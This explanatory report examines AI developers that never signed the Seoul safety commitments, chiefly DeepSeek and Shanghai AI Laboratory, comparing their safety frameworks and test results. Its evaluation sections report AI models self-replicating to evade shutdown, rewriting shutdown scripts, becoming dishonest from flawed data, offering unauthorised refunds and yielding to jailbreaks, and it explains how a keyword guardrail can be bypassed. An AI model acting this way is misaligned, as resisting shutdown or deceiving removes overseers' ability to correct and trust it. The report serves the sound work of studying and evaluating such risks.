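# AI developers that never signed the Seoul commitments and their safety documentation

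## The Seoul commitments and the developers outside them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies to manage the most severe risks of their most capable models and to publish their policies for doing so. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed then, and four more joined in February 2025. The twenty include most of the large American developers, but several of the most capable Chinese ones have not signed. These include DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that offers powerful models for anyone to download, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models.

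Companies may adopt safety policies because their competitors have, or only because a government asks them to. Developers that never signed the Seoul commitments offer a way to tell these explanations apart. A new case among them is DeepSeek, which published its first risk policy on 3 December 2026, as Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

### What the signatories promised

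The full text, with eight numbered commitments, is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. The central promise is to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a statement from the end of the Seoul summit, exempted only developers that had already published a framework.

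Under the commitments, a company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. The assessment covers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. The company also sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It has to explain how it chose these thresholds, give specific examples of situations that would exceed them, and monitor how close each model comes to them. A threshold may refer to a model's abilities, estimated risk, safeguards or setting of use, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

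Next the company explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or by guarding its unreleased weights, which are a trained model's numerical parameters. It also states beforehand what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. If no safeguard brings the risk back down, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining commitments are to keep improving their methods, assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they carry it out, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

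These promises give companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The text provides for no inspector or penalty. The promises apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a literal reading, a company whose models are less capable than the leading ones can sign and have few duties regarding those models until they catch up.

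| Date of joining | Companies |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | United States: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Inflection AI, IBM. Canada: Cohere. France: Mistral AI. South Korea: Samsung Electronics, Naver. United Arab Emirates: Technology Innovation Institute, G42. China: Zhipu.ai |
| 7 February 2025 | United States: Magic, Nvidia. China: 01.AI, MiniMax |

The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named the four additions on the day the British government listed them, three days before the French summit opened. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had been the only Chinese signatory until 01.AI and MiniMax were added as two of the four.

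The official record shows no new signatories after 7 February 2025. In June 2026, that was still the date of the last entry in the update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers on their safety practices, marked DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division as "Not Signed" in July 2026.

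### What counts as a safety framework

Safety frameworks predate the Seoul commitments. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company framework appeared that September. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identifies nine common parts and counts how many of the twelve companies' frameworks contain each.

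| Part | What it covers | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would make a model a severe risk | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access to a released model and on its behaviour | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will not release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop building | 8 |
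| Capability elicitation | Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise some safeguards, some oversight and occasional revision, the parts that demand the least of a developer. Fewer say what would make them stop. Capability elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do during testing, is the rarest part. Without it, testers may judge a model to be below a threshold that it has in fact crossed.

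For judging documents from developers outside the commitments, a safety framework can be defined as a published policy that states which severe risks the developer tests for, what results would trigger action, what action follows and who decides. Some signatories' frameworks barely meet this standard. According to METR, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, and Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI state no conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve policies and found a median of about 18 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every point would score only 54 percent. A non-signatory's policy may therefore be thin and still be comparable to signatories' policies.

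Companies also publish safety documents that serve different purposes from a safety framework. Suppose a new model might help a person with little training to make a biological weapon. A model card, the document that accompanies a release, would report the model's score on a test of biological knowledge. A content-safety policy would forbid users to ask for weapon recipes and describe how the developer blocks the answers. A statement of principles might say that AI should serve humanity. None of these commits the developer to act if the next model's test result is alarming. A framework does, through what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "if-then commitment", in which the developer fixes both the condition and the consequence before it knows the result. In the report's example, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use biological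 weapons, then the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

The distinction between content safety and severe risk is especially important in China, where the law already requires developers to do a good deal of content safety work. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the 2023 interim rules for generative AI services require providers to remove unlawful output promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. The institute adds that this duty is not directly tied to catastrophic events. A Chinese developer can therefore have a large compliance operation and many pages of safety documentation without having a safety framework.

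### The capable developers that never signed

Of the thousands of companies that have not signed the Seoul commitments, the ones that matter are those whose models could pose the risks in question. The Seoul definition of frontier AI is too narrow to identify them, since only two or three developers match the most advanced models at any moment. It is more useful to call a developer frontier-capable if it trains its own general-purpose models and at least one of them, when released, was no more than about a year behind the best closed models (those that companies keep on their own servers). The one-year cutoff is a convention, but a dangerous ability that appears in a leading model today could appear within a year in the models of any developer that passes this test, often in a form that anyone can download.

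Four non-signatories meet the test on published evidence. China Daily, summarising the report by Bengio and colleagues, reported that four sets of open-weight models had narrowed the gap with leading closed models, in some cases to less than a year. These were DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and the Kimi models of the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Singer (2025) had earlier discussed the same developers in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Singer noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, and that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 beat two leading American models on a range of benchmarks.

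The case for including the other Chinese candidates is weaker. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao models; Baidu, the search company, makes Ernie; and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, has its own model series. All three train general-purpose models on a large scale, but none of them appears in China Daily's comparison, so including them is a judgement about their resources and ambitions as much as their results. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, belongs on the list because it trains large models and, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports, has published its own risk framework.

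Outside China, fewer non-signatories might count as frontier developers, and the case for them is weaker. Apple is the best-known American company that has trained general-purpose models but is not among the twenty signatories. LG AI Research, the laboratory of the South Korean conglomerate LG, did not sign either, although South Korea co-hosted the summit and two other Korean companies signed.

| Developer | Main models | China's December 2024 pledge |
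|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V and R series | Signed |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Signed |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Signed |
| Baidu | Ernie | Signed |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Signed, through its cloud company Volcano Engine |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Not among the first signatories |
| StepFun | Step | Not among the first signatories |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern | Not among the first signatories |

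### China's pledge of December 2024

The last column of the table refers to a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 seventeen companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that takes guidance from China's industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the ministry, announced the pledge. Singer calls it an industry initiative with the implicit backing of the state, and adds that earlier work by the alliance had foreshadowed Chinese regulation. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance stayed out of the Seoul commitments but made these safety promises at the invitation of a body close to government. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed both. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), AGORA's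 English text of the pledge, gives DeepSeek's name as "DeepQuest", so its signature is easy to miss.

The Chinese pledge has six parts. Signatories promise to appoint a leader and a team for safety, test models with simulated attacks before release, protect data, secure their computing infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and research advanced risks such as those of AI agents. Singer found that the wording was close to the Seoul text, and identical in places, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the pledge.

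But the Chinese signatories left out the hardest promises. They agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but the text doesn't mention thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, oblige them to withhold a model, or set a date for publishing a framework. Singer suggests this was because the Chinese government wanted AI to lift the economy, and firm limits might have looked like a return to the regulatory crackdown on technology companies a few years earlier. The Chinese text does include a line on safety measures for open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not mention and where Chinese developers have the most at stake. When the organisers reissued the pledge in July 2025, they put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, according to AI Frontiers.

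A company could keep all of these promises without writing a safety framework. If a signatory of the Chinese pledge later adopts thresholds and conditions for withholding a model, it has gone beyond what the industry alliance asked of it in 2024, and something other than the pledge must explain why.

### Peer emulation and government brokering

One candidate explanation is *peer emulation*, in which a company adopts a policy because its competitors have, without a government asking for it. The other is *government brokering*, in which a government invites, negotiates or announces companies' promises without making them law. The Seoul commitments are a clear case of brokering, because the UK government wrote in its press release that the two hosts had "secured" the companies' agreement. China's pledge is a less direct case, because an industry body acted as an intermediary between the ministry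 and the companies.

The signatories' behaviour cannot show whether government brokering or peer influence leads companies to publish safety frameworks. All twelve company frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 came from firms that had promised governments to write one, which may reflect the governments' influence. But several companies had begun to publish before the summit, so the governments may have endorsed a practice that was already spreading among competitors. The companies most inclined to follow their peers may also have been the most willing to sign. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of companies that have published frameworks, showed that eight of the twenty signatories had none for severe risks, including all three Chinese signatories.

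Non-signatories are a better test of emulation than signatories because they have no Seoul promise to keep. If they publish safety frameworks anyway, they must have another reason, and their competitors' example is an obvious candidate. If they publish none after years of competing with companies that do, then emulation is weak or works only among companies that share investors, staff and customers.

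Several things complicate this test. Singer reports that the organizers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but does not name the companies. Some non-signatories may therefore have turned down a government's request rather than never received one. Law has since become a third possible reason to write a framework, besides copying peers and keeping a voluntary promise. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives detailed guidance on what one should contain. METR presents passages from both alongside the company policies. Developers may also reach similar conclusions separately because their models have become more dangerous.

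A policy's timing and content can help to separate these causes, but resemblance alone proves little. The Seoul text shares its main ideas with the earliest company frameworks, so a new policy with thresholds and stopping conditions could be based on either. Better evidence would be a policy that borrows something found in no official text, or one that appears soon after a competitor's move and long after the last government request. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had already made promises to a body under the industry ministry, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed. Moonshot and StepFun are the Chinese developers with the fewest known promises to any government. A framework from either would therefore be the hardest to attribute to government brokering, although officials can also make requests in private.

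## Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which never signed the Seoul commitments, published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, seventeen months before DeepSeek's first policy. The framework covers severe AI risks, and the laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that calls itself an independent social enterprise. The laboratory has state backing and wrote the framework for other developers to adopt. It appears to have taken up the signatories' practice without having promised to, but whether this is peer emulation depends on what kind of document the framework is and where its ideas came from.

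### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already proposed the framework's main idea, a "yellow line" that would warn developers before a model reached a "red line" of extreme risk. Models would need only basic testing below the yellow line and much stricter checks above it. The title refers to the principle that safety should advance in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

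Version 1.0, released in July 2025, made the two lines part of a full procedure. That month, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also released a first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

Version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, is a second test report and does not change the framework's text. The project's web page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists it as an "incremental update". In this edition, also called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated every area except biological and chemical risks and collusion, and tested countermeasures.

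Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. It keeps the red and yellow lines and has separate red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). That paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is a companion to version 2.0 for open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, a Seoul signatory, and released it in November 2026.

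### How a developer classifies a model

Version 2.0 has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process.

AI45Lab groups risks into four domains by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human oversight. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in settings such as critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between widely used AI and existing institutions. This definition of systemic risk is narrower than the one in EU rules.

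For each risk, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line marks an early sign that a model is approaching it. To assess a model against these lines, the developer considers three factors, which the laboratory abbreviates as E-T-C. The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model and the controls that apply there. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. A test score alone is therefore not enough, since a model that is acceptable on a monitored server may be too dangerous as a free download.

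The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone, adds safeguards and evaluates it again until the remaining risk is acceptable. For the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. The developer's risk committees and review boards are responsible for the process.

All three yellow-zone measures require users to access the model through the developer, which the developer cannot enforce once anyone can download the weights. This is the main reason for the companion document, which changes what each zone requires.

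| Zone | General approach | Adaptation for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reported problems |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and require authorisation | Release in stages, to approved users only, or through the developer's servers while it evaluates a release of the weights |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release; if the weights are already public, rely on measures by others, such as hosting platforms |

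Tse and colleagues also recommend stricter thresholds for open models. Developers should judge a model by the most a well-resourced attacker could make it do after further training, because such training can cheaply remove its safeguards. One skilled team can do this training and share the modified model with people who could not have made it themselves.

The companion adds a fourth factor, society's resilience, which includes defences such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A model crosses a threshold when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. This makes sense in principle, but Tse and colleagues leave the weighing to "holistic judgment" and give no separate test for each factor. Two developers could therefore apply the companion in good faith and place the same model in different zones.

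### Biological weapons, from threat to test

In the biological case, for example, the threat is a malicious person who wants to produce a dangerous pathogen but lacks the skill. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the corresponding red line from version 1.0 as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

A developer applying E-T-C would ask whether this person could use the model unobserved, how much training and equipment they already have, and which missing skill the model could supply. The framework prescribes benchmarks for the last question. WMDP-Bio measures hazardous biological knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while LAB-Bench tests practical research skills. Shanghai AI Laboratory's own tests also have models look for mistakes in laboratory protocols, because help with failed experiments could matter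 more to a novice than textbook facts.

If the results put a model over the yellow line but not the red one, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers could verify users and block dangerous requests. Under the companion, a developer that planned to publish the weights would withhold them or limit who could download them. If the model crossed the red line, either developer would have to consider stopping the release or further development.

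The framework is weakest in how it connects benchmarks to the red line. The benchmarks measure what a model knows, but the red line concerns what people could do in the world. A human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help, is the best way to connect the two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are missing in some areas and that they use benchmark scores instead. Using scores this way still requires someone to decide what score is too high.

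### What the laboratory's tests found

In the July 2025 tests, Chen and colleagues placed every model in the green or yellow zone and none in the red. Persuasion raised the most concern, with most models in the yellow zone.

For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues selected thirteen models from ten developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ended the evaluation on 31 January 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models. They ran the cyber, persuasion and malicious-code tests below on ten of the thirteen models.

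| Model | Cyber attack score (0 to 1) | Shifted another model's opinion | Changed another model's vote | Used malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 | 98.8% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 82.6% | 65.3% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-max | 0.190 | 95.5% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 0.170 | 82.2% | 94.4% | 88.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.166 | 97.1% | 83.6% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.161 | 98.8% | 92.7% | 95.0% |
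| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.153 | 95.3% | 68.0% | 82.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.075 | 90.7% | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.063 | 89.0% | 71.4% | 88.2% |
| Grok 4 | 0.012 | 92.2% | 79.2% | 94.4% |

In the cyber offence tests, agents tried to break into 32 simulated computer environments, with five attempts at each. Seventeen environments had a single vulnerable machine, seven had several machines, five required the agent to move from one machine to the next, and three had an up-to-date firewall. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores for these four groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 59 percent of the single-machine tasks but only 37 percent of those with several machines, where agents often wasted time on machines that had no flaw. No agent completed the longest chain of attacks.

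Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table of scores lists one success in three for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The overall scores include these successes, and without them Claude's would fall to about 0.27. In the test of the countermeasure, an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns, and by the fifth round the defender was fixing 90 percent of the flaws without disrupting the service.

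**Persuasion.** In this test, the models tried to change another AI model's opinions and votes, and each succeeded more than half the time. This is indirect evidence about danger to people. In the laboratory's earlier experiment with human participants, which is more direct evidence, more capable models were generally more persuasive. Liu and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to resist persuasion, which reduced the average shift in their opinions by 62 and 49 percent. Such training could protect AI agents from manipulation, but not human users.

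**Strategic deception.** Liu and colleagues tested whether flawed training data could accidentally make a model dishonest. They trained four open-weight models on ordinary instructions mixed with incorrect medical answers, then compared each model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. When incorrect answers made up only 1 percent of the mix, dishonesty rose by roughly 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Cleaner data reduced the effect but did not remove it.

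**Uncontrolled AI research.** These tests were mostly about agents that learn unsafe behaviour as they accumulate memories and tools. Eleven models could consult records of past interactions that had earned good feedback. In customer service, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0 to 100 percent. Agents learned, for example, to offer unauthorised refunds. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero in all four fields tested. The samples were small, with about ten cases per field.

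The malicious-code test was much larger, with 371 cases in which an agent looking for software online found a project containing such code. A safety reminder reduced Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 95 to 3 percent but barely affected Kimi K2's. In another experiment, an agent rewrote its own instructions after exposure to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Four models given those instructions became slightly harder to attack, perhaps because many posts on the site discussed security. These experiments provide useful evidence about the reliability of agents, but they don't test whether AI could escape control while developing other AI.

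**Self-replication.** Liu and colleagues used 21 older model variants for this test. Each agent ran a service on a computer cluster while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The agent could escape by setting up a separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 percent, while fourteen variants never did. Many kept adding copies to the deployment under attack. The instructions told each agent to keep its service available, so copying itself was a way to do its job and does not necessarily show a wish to survive.

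Liu and colleagues conclude that "current risks are manageable", but they do not sort the models into zones as the first report did. They find that most agents will use malicious code but do not say whether that crosses a yellow line, so developers cannot tell from their report what they should do about it.

### A template for other developers

The framework contains most of what a safety framework needs, but no developer has promised to follow it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* presents the framework as an exemplar for developers of general-purpose models to adopt.

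The laboratory's later publications fit this description. On the project's web page, AI45Lab presents the framework as a way for "teams" to assess and prioritise risks, and makes no promise about the laboratory's own releases. Liu and colleagues write of a responsibility to understand and reduce the risks of increasingly capable systems, but do not commit to withholding any model. The thirteen models they selected include none of the laboratory's own. METR left the framework off its December 2025 list of developers' safety policies.

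The framework is therefore best treated as a template, with only the developers that adopt it counted as having a policy of their own. A template can still be influential, as when DeepSeek used the framework's red lines in its December 2026 policy.

### Western sources and state backing

The laboratory's citations show that its framework draws on Western ones. *Towards AI-45° Law* presents the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" existing approaches such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards as a model's abilities become more dangerous. Liu and colleagues cite that policy along with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and METR's original proposal.

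Shanghai AI Laboratory took at least one distinction from a competitor's documents. Citing Google, it divides cyber risk into "uplift", where AI makes a human attacker more effective, and "autonomy", where AI carries out the attack itself. It chose different tests for each. The Seoul text does not tell developers how to divide up cyber risk.

It is harder to establish whether the laboratory acted independently of government. The acknowledgements in the February 2026 report name colleagues and Concordia AI but no ministry or regulator. This is weak evidence of independence, since a state-backed institute may anticipate what officials want. The timing also allows for official influence. China's reissued industry pledge came out in the same month as version 1.0 of the framework and included a call to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields".

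The state may also have had a motive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, mainly to take part in global discussions. A framework that foreign experts would recognise could serve the same purpose. The government's priority on growth, which may have softened the industry pledge, could also help explain why the framework is a template that restricts nobody.

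The framework should not count as one published without government involvement, even though there is no sign that officials ordered it. It is good evidence that ideas from Western companies reached Chinese developers, but poor evidence that competition alone makes a company restrict itself. It also makes copying harder to trace, because a Chinese company whose policy resembles Anthropic's or Google's may have copied them directly or taken the same ideas from this state-backed laboratory.

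## DeepSeek's safety record before December 2026

DeepSeek published very little about severe risks between December 2024 and November 2026, the two years before its first policy. It produced one detailed report on harmful content and several model cards without safety tests, and it paid for one outside assessment. None of these was a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade.

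### The R1 paper and its Nature version

DeepSeek announced V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024. The AI Agent Index, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the model's safety policies as "Unknown" in its entry *DeepSeek-V3*. DeepSeek followed V3 in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

The original R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the model with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming but includes no safety tests. It mentions safety in two places. The first describes a late stage of training in which DeepSeek rewarded harmless responses, judging the written reasoning as well as the final answer. The second reports that this training led R1 to refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7 percent on the test and could have scored over 70 percent without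 the safety training.

Outside researchers ran safety tests that DeepSeek had not. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025) reports that R1 gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and offers some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3.

DeepSeek published its own safety tests of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) acknowledges that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning could make such plans more workable. It adds that further training could weaken a public model's safeguards. DeepSeek had trained R1 for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

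The test results are in a supplement to the Nature paper, and a revised version of the original paper also contains the safety report. DeepSeek compared R1 and V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It tested its own models alone and with its "risk control system", the guardrails on its official service. The results for the other companies' models reflect any guardrails those companies used.

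DeepSeek's guardrails first compare each user's question with a list of keywords. If there is a match, they send the conversation to V3 with eleven safety standards. The service withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation. A harmful question that contains none of the keywords never reaches this review. The standards also cover much more than severe risks. One forbids help with weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking, along with gambling and drugs, while others deal with swearing, investment tips and promises that a chatbot cannot keep.

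On six public safety benchmarks, R1 with guardrails averaged 95.0 percent, about level with Claude and Qwen2.5. Without guardrails, it averaged 85.9 percent, the lowest in the comparison. The entire difference came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where R1 scored 89.3 percent with guardrails and 35.0 percent without them. DeepSeek attributed R1's weakness there to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. It gave only one score for each of the other five benchmarks, so the averages are little evidence of how much the guardrails matter elsewhere.

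DeepSeek also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, consisting of 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 topics and their English translations. A version of GPT-4o labelled every answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in over 95 percent of the sampled cases. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

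| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with guardrails | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
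| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with guardrails | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that R1's own safety is "generally at a moderate level" and comparable with GPT-4o's. That is fair for ordinary questions, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. OpenAI's guardrails may have helped GPT-4o, but they cannot explain the gap between R1 and V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and also tested without guardrails. That gap supports the suspicion in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that training a model to reason can make it less safe.

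In its safety report, DeepSeek also overstates how safely R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour. It writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on them, which is true only with guardrails. Without guardrails, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 percent of these questions, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

In another test, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages. R1 scored 74.2 percent without guardrails and 85.9 percent with them, compared with 88.3 percent for Claude. A refusal earned four points out of five, so a model that refused everything would have scored 80 percent.

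DeepSeek's content-safety testing of R1 was serious, and the company published results that reflect badly on the model. It also advised developers who run R1 themselves to add similar guardrails. But the tests measure whether R1's answers are appropriate, not whether it could give a novice real help with a biological weapon or would resist human control. DeepSeek also did not name any result that would have led it to withhold a model.

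Peer review is a plausible reason for the safety report. DeepSeek released R1 without safety tests and added them to a version of the paper that it submitted to a scientific journal. Its pledge to China's AI industry alliance in December 2024 is another possible reason, since signatories promised to test models with simulated attacks and tell the public about their limits. However, the pledge also covered later models, and DeepSeek's documents for those contain much less about safety.

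### Model cards and technical reports in 2026

By late April 2026, DeepSeek's *Transparency* page listed a technical report and a model card for each of V3.2 and V4. The V3.2 card is dated 17 April, four and a half months after the model's release (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April and published its card three days later. The V4 card covers both V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash.

The V4 card includes no safety test results and does not mention severe risks. It describes the model's design, licence, intended uses and training data, with particular attention to copyright and personal information (DeepSeek, 2026). Its "Acceptable Use Policy" section refers customers who use the model through DeepSeek's servers to DeepSeek's terms of service, and refers those who download the weights only to the MIT License, a permissive open-source licence.

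The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has chapters on architecture, computing infrastructure, training and performance, but none on safety. *Limitations & Safety* (2026), an unsigned online commentary on the report, also notes the lack of a safety section.

DeepSeek let anyone download V4 Pro without publishing any test of whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, though it may have run such tests privately. This omission matters more for V4 than it did for R1 because V4 is far more capable. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro trailed the leading models by about three to six months in reasoning.

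The April version was a preview. DeepSeek released the finished model, V4 Pro 0813, on 13 August 2026, according to an NVIDIA listing that refers users to the April technical report. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reproduces the new model's introduction, which emphasises "greatly enhanced agentic capabilities", meaning the model is better at carrying out tasks with software tools. Such improvements can also make a model more useful to an attacker.

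### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813

In November 2026, three months after that release, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, the first severe-risk assessment that DeepSeek is known to have commissioned. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These five areas closely match the five red lines in version 2.0 of the framework that Concordia AI had written with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

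Concordia AI had black-box access, so it could send requests to the model and study its responses but not examine or change its internal workings. It tested the model with and without guardrails and compared it with four others: the April preview of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It also checked whether the model might have seen benchmark questions in training, and searched the test logs for signs that the model had recognised a test or found a way to cheat.

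| Risk area | Main findings for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Can help users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but does not match the strongest models in advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds |
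| Harmful manipulation | Manipulates less covertly than the April version and avoids harmful persuasion more often, but still less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, but sometimes interferes with its own shutdown |

V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. This is mildly reassuring, since the model probably gave attackers little that they could not get elsewhere, but a model can trail its competitors and still be dangerous. Concordia AI's main concerns about misuse were cyberattacks and biology.

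In 40 percent of relevant cases in the shutdown tests, the model without guardrails rewrote the scripts that would have turned it off. Guardrails reduced this to 12 percent.

Concordia AI urges caution about these figures because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, particularly in the Shutdown-Resistance and Agentic-Misalignment benchmarks. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, or it may treat the situation as a puzzle and do things it would not otherwise do. The 40 percent figure is good evidence that the model can interfere with its shutdown, but a poor estimate of how often it would do so in practice.

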